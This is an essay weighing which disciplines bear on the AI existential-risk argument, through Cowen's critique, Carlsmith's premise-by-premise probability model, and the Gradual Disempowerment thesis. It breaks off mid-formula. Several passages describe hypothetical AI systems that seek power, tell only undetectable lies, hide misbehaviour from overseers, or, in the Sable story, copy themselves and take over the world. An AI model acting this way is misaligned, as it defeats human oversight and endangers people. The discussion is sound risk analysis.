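# Does the case for AI risk need historians, politicians and other non-technical fields? How expertise is weighed across disciplines

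## The claim that AI-safety thinking is too narrow

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Its most disputed part concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two overlapping communities, neither an academic discipline, developed much of the argument that AI could pose such a risk. Critics say that their members know a lot about computing, probability and moral philosophy but too little about history, politics and how societies behave, and that nobody can judge a danger to society without understanding those subjects.

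The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members write about reasoning under uncertainty, including how far to revise a belief when new evidence arrives and how psychological biases lead people astray. AI risk was an early theme because Yudkowsky already believed that people would find it very hard to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The community is loosely defined. When the journalist Ezra Klein brought it up in an interview, he named LessWrong, the blog Slate Star Codex, the writer Julia Galef and the economist Robin Hanson. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces this list in *What's Wrong With the Rationality Community*, published on Bet On It.

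Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Some of its money goes to ordinary causes such as malaria nets, and some goes to reducing existential risk. Its donors have funded much AI-safety work. Many effective altruists are also rationalists.

Their argument about AI starts from the prospect that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. A capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction, and people might then permanently lose control.

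### The printing press and the case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made an influential case that AI-safety thinking is too narrow in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He has also supported the field, paying for some alignment work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, he said that effective altruism attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew of.

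The essay starts from two conditions that have held for most living Americans: their country dominated much of the world, and technology did not change radically. Cowen wrote that AI ends the second. He gave the example of the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and had a part in the Wars of Religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day, or at the start of the fossil-fuel era, had any real idea of what was coming. People can imperfectly predict the near-term effects of such a technology, but little beyond them. So Cowen would not argue point by point with someone who predicts a high chance of extinction from AGI. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response," he wrote, meaning that every specific scenario, including extinction, should be treated as unlikely.

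He also argued that people who reason about the future from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together. His example was a nine-part argument that rests on eight concepts from an eleven-year-old LessWrong discussion. He denied that anyone could choose safety by stopping AI development. The old stability is ending anyway, he argued, so a society that halts it gets the upheaval without the benefits, and may also let China take the lead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", and thought this was more obvious the longer one's view of history.

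Cowen had been more specific about the knowledge he wanted in his St Andrews talk, where he called philosophy one useful tool alongside economics, history, management and ordinary prudence. He thought effective altruists relied on it too heavily. He was also at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists he knew, and thought it was most likely to arise from Ukraine or Taiwan. He thought neither the movement nor he himself had anything in particular to add on those questions.

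Cowen's reasoning about nuclear war was arithmetical. If the chance of a war in any one year is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand (a figure for illustration, not Cowen's), that is about 63% over a thousand years. The arithmetic is sound, given a value for *p*, but it produces a forecast about the next millennium. That fits poorly with his claim three months later that nobody is good at predicting even the medium term.

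### The missing model

Cowen made a more exacting demand on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. He told its host, Russ Roberts, that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, and that nobody had produced one in some twenty years of discussion. A LessWrong thread, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him on the AI literature: "there isn't a single model done." Epidemiologists and climate scientists had models, and even a critic who dislikes those models can inspect their assumptions and test their results against data.

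Models did exist for part of the argument. Ajeya Cotra, then at the effective-altruist funder Open Philanthropy, had modelled when computing power might suffice for AI that transforms the economy, and her colleague Tom Davidson had modelled how fast AI might progress from that point. Neither model covers how a transformed economy would lead to human extinction. The literature on that step consisted of prose arguments, or chains of premises with a probability attached to each.

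Readers of the thread disagreed about whether anyone could do better. One asked how someone ten million years ago would have modeled the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The forecaster would have had to speculate about weapons that did not exist yet.

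Another reader thought one part of the problem, self-improvement, could be modelled, and offered $300 for a model. On this view, the key question is how much each round of self-improvement returns. In the computer game *Factorio*, mining machines yield the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore patches. An optimising compiler (a program that turns code into an efficient executable) can also improve itself repeatedly, but nobody expects runaway growth from it. A good model would show which of the two AI research resembles, without implying that a self-improving AI killed everyone in 1982. A third reader built a small simulation in which alignment first rises, then collapses once AI systems' skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. He said Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

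Cowen's demand for a model tested against data is fair for the question about returns, where data on computing power and algorithms exist, but it is poorly suited to the political parts of the problem. No such model can predict whether China will attack Taiwan, yet Cowen takes that danger very seriously.

### Uncertainty about outcomes is not evidence of safety

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called Cowen's central inference the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He gave the example of astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what to expect, he argued, but that would be no reason to relax.

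Alexander then considered a sounder argument that Cowen might have meant, which is that technologies almost never kill everyone, so the risk should start out very low. This depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Of a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander countered that about a dozen times, one species in the human line has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. His history is shaky, since fossils rarely show why an early human species disappeared, and anyone who wanted to use the comparison seriously would need a palaeoanthropologist. But he was right that a base rate settles nothing until someone defends the choice of reference class. The list of inventions is also biased, because nobody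 would be alive to compile it if one of them had killed everyone.

Cowen may also have meant that extinction is only one of a great many possible outcomes. Alexander replied that the number of outcomes depends on how the person listing them divides them up. Dividing the friendly outcomes more finely could lower extinction's share of the list from 1% to 0.5% without changing the danger. Finally, Cowen may have meant that an unproven risk counts as zero. Alexander compared this with doctors saying early in the pandemic that there was no evidence the coronavirus could spread between people.

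Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He also wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, but this rule has the same problem he found in Cowen's argument. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will enslave everyone" and "AI will make everyone rich" cannot each have a probability of 50%. Cowen's "distant possibility" and Alexander's 33% both need reasons specific to AI, because ignorance alone yields neither.

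Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, gave such a reason in a paragraph-by-paragraph response to the essay. He would apply Cowen's agnosticism to nearly every technology, and to AI in the short term, but not to systems that pass a certain threshold of capability, which would be more than tools. He also rejected the idea that extinction is a single remote scenario that depends on many specific things happening. Once the most powerful intelligence in the world is no longer human, he argued, most outcomes are very bad by human standards, and this holds even if many of the detailed assumptions are dropped.

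Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree largely about how many of the paths AI could take would end in catastrophe. Cowen is right to discount the risk if only one narrow path leads there, but not if most paths do, even if nobody knows which one AI will take. The history of printing cannot settle this, because a press does not act on its own. But Mowshowitz's claim that most paths end in catastrophe does not follow from uncertainty either, and needs support from what people know about how AI systems acquire goals.

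Cowen makes two other points that are stronger. A long argument with no data between its steps deserves less confidence than its author usually feels, and the risk of building AI is only meaningful when compared with the risk of not building it. His agnosticism is weaker, partly because he does not keep to it. In the essay where he argues against prediction, he also predicts that AI will do considerably more good than harm. He made another confident claim, about the chatbots of the time, in an early 2023 interview with the magazine *The Point*, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He said AI could not destroy the world because it did not think and had no suitable way of acting on the physical world.

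More recently, Cowen has made medium-term forecasts. According to a summary of one of his talks in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. In an interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he used as a guide the American software boom of 1995 to 1998, when productivity rose by about half a percentage point. This is a better use of history than the printing-press argument, because it treats past growth as a reference class and produces a number that others can check.

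### Knowledge, confidence and standing

The criticism that AI-safety thinking is too narrow combines three claims: that AI-safety communities lack knowledge needed to assess the risk, that they are more confident than their evidence allows, and that they have no right to decide for everyone else. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

People who make the claim about knowledge often list who is missing, usually historians and politicians. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), Cowen instead pointed to national security specialists, who study how destructive acts spread through a society, and remarked that he had not seen a flood of them raise the alarm about AI. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan called for expertise from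 many disciplines, and took the history of technology as a reason to worry more about the people who control it than about the machines. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article by social scientists and others, opens by objecting that debate revolves around whether the models are intelligent, autonomous agents. If these critics are right, the AI-safety communities' training has shaped which dangers they notice.

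To show that AI-safety thinking is too narrow, critics need to find a step in the argument that depends on history or politics, and then domain experts (people with recognised training or research in the relevant field) who have studied that step and reject it for reasons the communities had missed. Counting historians would not settle the question. Specialists' silence is also weak evidence of their views. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* lists other reasons why specialists close to the community avoid the subject: they feel they understand it too little, the readers are demanding, and the historians would rather write about strategic bombing in the Second World War. The best reason to want outsiders is correlated error, the tendency of people with shared training or sources, however able, to err in the same direction. But outsiders risk epistemic trespassing, which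 means judging a question in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills. An economist who judges what a language model can do runs that risk as much as a programmer who judges a question about the Reformation.

Confidence is a separate matter from breadth of knowledge, since a group can know little history and admit it. According to one side of a dialogue in Asterisk magazine, effective altruists more readily trust counterintuitive conclusions from modelling, and extrapolate them further, than people in progress studies, who look at what drives economic and technological advance. Cowen told Klein that the rationalists' outlook was "extremely culturally specific" and that he objected to anyone calling it the objective one. Caplan defended their methods as the best available but accused them of giving science-fiction scenarios such as hostile AI far more than the "microscopic"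 probability those scenarios deserve.

Cowen also compared AI experts, a much wider group than the rationalists, to American public-health experts during the pandemic. His May 2023 Bloomberg column, titled *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI* in the Mercatus Center's version, opens with the public-health experts' failures over testing, schools and vaccines.

Measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, would test the claim about confidence. About 80% of the claims a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence should prove true. Researchers can measure calibration on short-range questions about AI and compare the communities with domain experts and with superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They can also test whether pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one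 by a stated rule, gives more accurate forecasts than the individuals do. Nobody can measure calibration on extinction itself, so any verdict there relies on the assumption that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Outside review is another check, one that critics and defenders of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, have argued over.

Forecasting records don't determine who should have a say in the response to AI risk. A group could estimate the danger perfectly and still have no right to impose its remedy, and a citizen who has never made a forecast still has a vote. Cowen's notice of the EconTalk episode, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reposts the programme's summary of his view, including the objection that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. Lazar and colleagues objected to the influence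 of a "powerful group of AI technologists". Some critics judge whether the view is true by who holds it. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, complained of this in Price (2023), quoting an article that traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". An argument's origin may be a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

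The evidence relevant to standing is political. It concerns who would bear the losses from a pause or a disaster, who has agreed to run the risk, and whom the decision-makers must answer to. These questions apply equally to anyone who would slow AI down, to the companies that build it, and to Cowen when he writes that "we" should take the plunge.

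## Which steps of the AI-risk argument belong to which field

Writing out the AI-risk argument in full makes it easier to find the steps that depend on history or politics. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

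The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. An APS system is an AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands roughly what it would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned in practice if it seeks power in ways nobody intended in the circumstances it actually meets after release. A system that would do so only in circumstances that never arise counts as aligned in practice.

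| Premise | Probability | Running product | Fields whose evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, economics of research |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Machine learning, economics |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% | Machine learning, economics of competition, organisational behaviour |
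| 4. Serious failure: released systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Machine learning, organisational behaviour, political science, history |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Political science, history, computer and military security |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

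Carlsmith published the report in April 2021 with an overall probability of about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10% in a note, without specifying which premises' probabilities he had changed.

### Technical premises with a social half

The feasibility step belongs mostly to machine learning. Carlsmith's 65% for this step is his own forecast, informed by earlier Open Philanthropy investigations and expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

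Carlsmith's doubts about the incentives premise are technical, although the premise sounds like economics. Companies might get the same work done with collections of specialised programs that do not plan or understand power, and then nobody would need an APS system. He uses "incentive" as an economist might. If people will buy tables, and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones.

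Alignment difficulty is partly about organisations, though it sounds technical. The premise is that aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to release, and what looks good enough depends on who is deciding. Profit, prestige and fear of being beaten by a rival push a company towards release, while liability, regulation and executives' concern for their own safety hold it back. Competition can weaken that restraint because safety work takes time. A developer who does it properly may fall behind one who skimps, and then has a reason to skimp too.

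Carlsmith does not treat this race as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but he points out that they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. He calls the outcome for AI an empirical question. Economists who study regulated industries and sociologists who study how firms treat warnings from their own engineers have relevant evidence, while machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of either subject.

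The serious-failure premise sets its threshold at a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave before stronger ones do, and he calls these episodes warning shots. If people respond to them well enough, they will prevent a failure of that size, but he thinks they may not. Developers might penalise a system for lying and produce one that tells only the lies they cannot detect. More capable systems might foresee which misbehaviour people would catch and avoid it, so that the warnings stop while the problem remains. Some companies or governments might also understand the danger and carry on anyway.

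Machine-learning researchers can test whether training removes misbehaviour or only hides it. The question of whether governments act on warnings belongs to political scientists and historians, and Carlsmith relies on a handful of comparisons to answer it. Climate policy makes him pessimistic, while the limits that countries have placed on human cloning and nuclear power give him some hope. In a footnote he calls his account of the cloning and nuclear cases his "current impression of the story", so a specialist in any of these cases might have good reason to change Carlsmith's probability estimate.

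The disempowerment premise depends even more on social facts. How useful a system's hacking skill is depends on the defences of its time. An AI that outperforms every individual expert may still lose to an organisation of experts with their own AI tools. To gain power on a large scale, it would need money, computing hardware and probably human help. It would have to get that help through payment, persuasion or threats. Criminologists and historians of coups study how small groups gain and lose that kind of leverage. Carlsmith describes these mechanisms at some length but justifies the 40% in only a few sentences. He writes that a trillion dollars of damage is a long way from total loss of control, but that a world that has let things go that far is in serious trouble.

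Another analysis of the same argument has a similar imbalance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises into its own list of claims and adds one about situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is still in training. The review keeps disempowerment as a single claim, though a political scientist would probably want to split that up too, since gaining power and keeping it permanently are different problems.

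The last premise belongs to ethics, and Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about it. Someone who expected AI systems to build a good future of their own could reject both the premise and the argument's conclusion. Carlsmith thinks such a future is unlikely. He adds that people may one day have good reason to share power with AI, but he objects to their losing it by accident.

### How far the social premises move the total

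If the other five numbers stay fixed, the total is about 12.8% of the probability given to disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40%, the total is 5.1%. If a historian persuaded him that societies nearly always bring such threats under control, and he lowered his 40% to 10%, the total would fall to about 1.3%. If the historian instead persuaded him to raise it to 80%, the total would be about 10%.

Changes to the technical forecast can have a smaller effect. A reader who is certain that companies will build APS systems before 2070, and so sets both feasibility and incentives at 100%, gets a total risk of just under 10%, which is slightly less than double the original estimate.

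The larger problem is that one social judgement enters the calculation three times. How well companies and governments handle danger affects which systems they release, whether they respond to warning shots, and whether they can stop an AI that has begun to take power. If Carlsmith is too pessimistic about this, and the right figures for alignment difficulty, serious failure and disempowerment are each half of his, the total falls to about 0.6%. If he is too optimistic, and each should be 50% higher, it rises to about 17%. These adjustments are only illustrations, since part of the alignment premise is technical, but they show that the total could vary more than twentyfold depending on one judgement about institutions.

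Carlsmith does not claim much precision. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also says that he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues heavily selected for worrying about it, which probably biases him in ways he cannot fully correct. This is the problem of correlated error, and it affects the premises where his circle has the least training.

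### The objection to multiplying stages

Yudkowsky has argued that breaking a claim into many stages and multiplying their probabilities reliably gives an answer that is too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything more than 80% or 90% likely, so each added stage lowers the product whether or not it adds real doubt. Five stages at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%.

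People also find it hard to accept the earlier premises fully before judging the next one. A political scientist asked whether humanity would lose control to AI might picture today's governments and give a low probability. But the disempowerment premise concerns a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, probably after years of smaller incidents, and where governments have already failed at least once. Even an expert who knows a lot of history will answer a different question if they overlook this condition.

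The conclusion also doesn't strictly require every premise. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that the premises leave out.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith starts from what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Eli would rather start from what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this with a concern of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the argument may be more naturally disjunctive, with many separate ways to fail. The starting point can affect the estimate. If safety requires good alignment techniques, careful developers and lasting international agreement, and each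 has a 70% chance given the others, the chance of safety is 34%. Someone could easily accept both those figures and Carlsmith's without noticing that they conflict.

Carlsmith replied to the multiple-stage objection in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He accepted that the problem was real but argued that not splitting a claim into stages can hide how many conditions it depends on. In an appendix to the report, he tried a version of the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

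This objection means that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement, but it does not justify a very high figure either. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To reach that number, anyone who thinks all six of Carlsmith's steps are necessary needs an average confidence of more than 99.9% in each. Whatever the total, the decomposition helps historians and people in other fields see which steps their evidence could correct, which a single number for the chance of doom does not.

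### Would superintelligence make politics irrelevant?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the social premises hardly matter once someone has built a sufficiently powerful AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's thesis is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They define superintelligence, the book's subject, as AI smarter than humanity collectively.

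Their argument, as Kraus reports it, begins with how companies train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but engineers cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave. A system trained to succeed at difficult tasks will act as though it has goals, and those goals may differ from what its makers rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with goals that far from its makers' intentions would have little use for humans. In a conflict with it, humans would lose as badly as cavalry from 1825 would against a modern army.

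If that is right, the probabilities of alignment difficulty, serious failure and disempowerment are all close to 100%, and historians' evidence can't lower them much. But part of the disagreement with Carlsmith is about what kind of system the argument concerns. His APS systems need only beat the best humans at some important tasks, and he warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant capable of anything. Human resistance could plausibly stop such a system. The case for disempowerment is much stronger for a system smarter than all of humanity together, although Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. A superintelligence might still have to wait for slow experiments, and it might face billions of other capable AI agents.

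Even this argument relies on social claims about the period before superintelligence exists. The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus notes that the story requires people to make many mistakes. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. There is no meaningful regulation, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect public alarm to make little difference, because "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". That is a generalisation about history, and Kraus says that assessing it properly would take another book.

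The disagreement depends on the technical question of whether there is a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. The answer determines how much the social premises matter. If there is a sharp break, methods that worked on the weaker systems may fail on the first dangerous one, and institutions will have no chance to learn from the failure. Otherwise, developers and governments get another chance to adjust with each generation of AI.

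Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international treaty to halt research that could lead to superintelligence. Whether governments would sign such a treaty and could enforce it are political questions. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about everything that would happen after superintelligence is built, they need political expertise more than most people do, because they think the only safe time to act is before anyone builds it.

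### Slow adoption and the least careful user

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics who called for wider expertise in 2023, has since developed the opposite position with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that a technology determines its own effects. Past inventions spread slowly and unevenly, and institutions shaped the results. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will take decades, and that on catastrophic risk there is work to do but "we're on track".

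In Carlsmith's terms, slow adoption gives people time to see warning shots and act on them, which lowers the chances of both serious failure and disempowerment. This argument is reasonable, and historians of technology can test it. But Carlsmith did not assume rapid progress, and his reasons for doubting that warnings will suffice, including systems that learn to hide misbehaviour, also apply to gradual progress. The history of adoption also mostly describes typical organisations, while his serious-failure premise can come true through the least careful ones. Even if most hospitals and banks take twenty years to trust an AI agent with important decisions, a company or an army might do so in the first year.

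The position also includes a technical assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", in a passage quoted in the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The histories of electricity and printing are of limited use in testing this assumption. If studies of AI systems contradict it, lessons from past technologies apply much less to AI.

They make a stronger case about the limits of technical expertise. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that a technology's social effects come from its interaction with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. It uses chatbots as an example. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did reports of "AI psychosis", a harm associated with chatbots that flatter their users. AI manipulation of elections, which many people had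 expected soon, had not materialised when the guide appeared in September 2025. These surprises are a good reason to distrust social forecasts by AI researchers. Since some of the surprises were harms, they are also a reason to doubt that anyone can know society is on track.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make the related complaint that speculative books about AGI treat it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind. On their account, optimists also skip the social steps.

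### A risk that needs no misaligned AI

Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which no AI seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence it gave them, and their votes and purchases may lose influence too.

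Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so most of the economy consists of people making things for one another. If AI does the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, or eventually to the machines themselves, and production shifts to serve whoever receives that income. Harmful ideologies are currently limited by their need for living followers, but AI systems could keep one going without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that is funded by AI profits and uses machines as police has less reason to listen to its citizens.

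Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They also present a simplified economic model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Ordinary workers in such an economy would see their wages rise until quite late.

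*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic, to distinguish them from misuse and misalignment. Solving the alignment problem as Carlsmith defines it would not remove them, because every AI involved could be doing what its owner asked. If the argument is sound, this risk adds to Carlsmith's total. Nearly every step in the argument belongs to social science. Kulveit and colleagues say so themselves, and list economics, political science, sociology and anthropology among the fields the problem requires. They list no affiliation with a department in any of these fields.

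The evidence about states comes mainly from countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. The comparison is useful, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists would want to know whether such revenue weakens established democracies or mostly stops new ones from developing. The first possibility is much more worrying for rich democracies that adopt AI.

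In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader criticism. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues use social science superficially and describe only feedback that worsens the risk, as if a society could slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to expectations as well as events. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise organise against it long before it does. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

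Jedlička overstates the case a little. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. But one of their examples, the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture, supports Jedlička. Many governments went on to tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors. The opposition largely won, though it took decades and a great many people died in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the voters and officials who beat the tobacco companies still had the kind of influence that AI would take away. Jedlička also does not show that conflict would make the outcome safer, since a backlash could lead either to good regulation or to a government that uses AI to suppress the backlash.

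Researchers can measure some of this as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. If labour's share fell sharply in several democracies but their governments stayed as responsive to voters as before, the comparison with oil states would look weak.

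## How to judge and combine experts from different fields

The AI-risk argument draws on several fields, so nobody can check every step first-hand. Most readers cannot check any of the steps and have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree can have good reasons to trust one over the other without first becoming an expert.

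Suppose an AI researcher and a historian disagree about Carlsmith's serious-failure premise. The researcher thinks governments will not react in time, because AI systems will learn to hide their misbehaviour. The historian thinks governments usually restrain a dangerous technology after the first bad accidents. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a listener could use to judge between them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party ratings (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

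The arguments are hard to use directly because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether it is true. The researcher's claims about training are esoteric, as are the historian's claims about why a government tightened its rules after a particular accident. But a listener can notice if one of them rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, for example if the historian never explains how governments would react to misbehaviour they cannot see. Goldman counts rebutting objections as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and he warns against relying on quick, polished replies. Someone who has argued about AI on internet forums for ten years will have more answers ready than a historian who met the argument last week. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the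 Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

Credentials help less than usual when the experts come from different fields. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers in the field found its holder competent in it. It is no evidence that the holder knows how governments behave, and a doctorate on the Reformation isn't much better evidence of that. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges, litigators and jurors can often tell from credentials and track record when an expert witness has strayed outside their field. Courts have an advantage because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to point this out. Levy doubts that ratings by third parties help when a dispute persists, because the listener then has to decide which raters to trust.

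Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI dispute, a researcher at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if AI development were paused. A researcher at a safety organisation may depend on donors who take the risk seriously, and the historian may be selling a book about technological panics. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement among colleagues then hides the problem. Researchers in a field that leaves out certain viewpoints may never gather some of the relevant evidence, and those in a field that competes for funding may exaggerate their findings.

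Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not. We can check the researcher's past predictions about AI in the same way, along with any predictions the historian made about legislation. We cannot usefully check predictions of human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to learn from one that came true.

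The effects of even past events can be hard to measure. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But according to other research, overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists still disagree about how many deaths a recession caused, an outsider will struggle to judge who predicted its effects correctly.

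Levy concludes that laypeople lack the expertise needed to use Goldman's criteria well. He thinks they do use them, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who trusts AI-safety researchers will accept the people those researchers rate highly, and someone who trusts their critics will accept the people the critics rate highly. This fairly describes long disputes such as the one over climate change, where one side has worked hard to look credible. It is less convincing for AI, where the dispute is newer and forecasts can be checked every year. A listener who wants a probability can also give both experts some weight instead of choosing between them.

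### What agreement is worth

A layperson can easily count how many experts agree, but Goldman used probability theory to show why the count can be worthless. He gives only the algebra, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an expert, X, accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. X's acceptance is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four. A listener who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%.

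In general, the listener multiplies X's ratio by a second one for Y:

P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is false)

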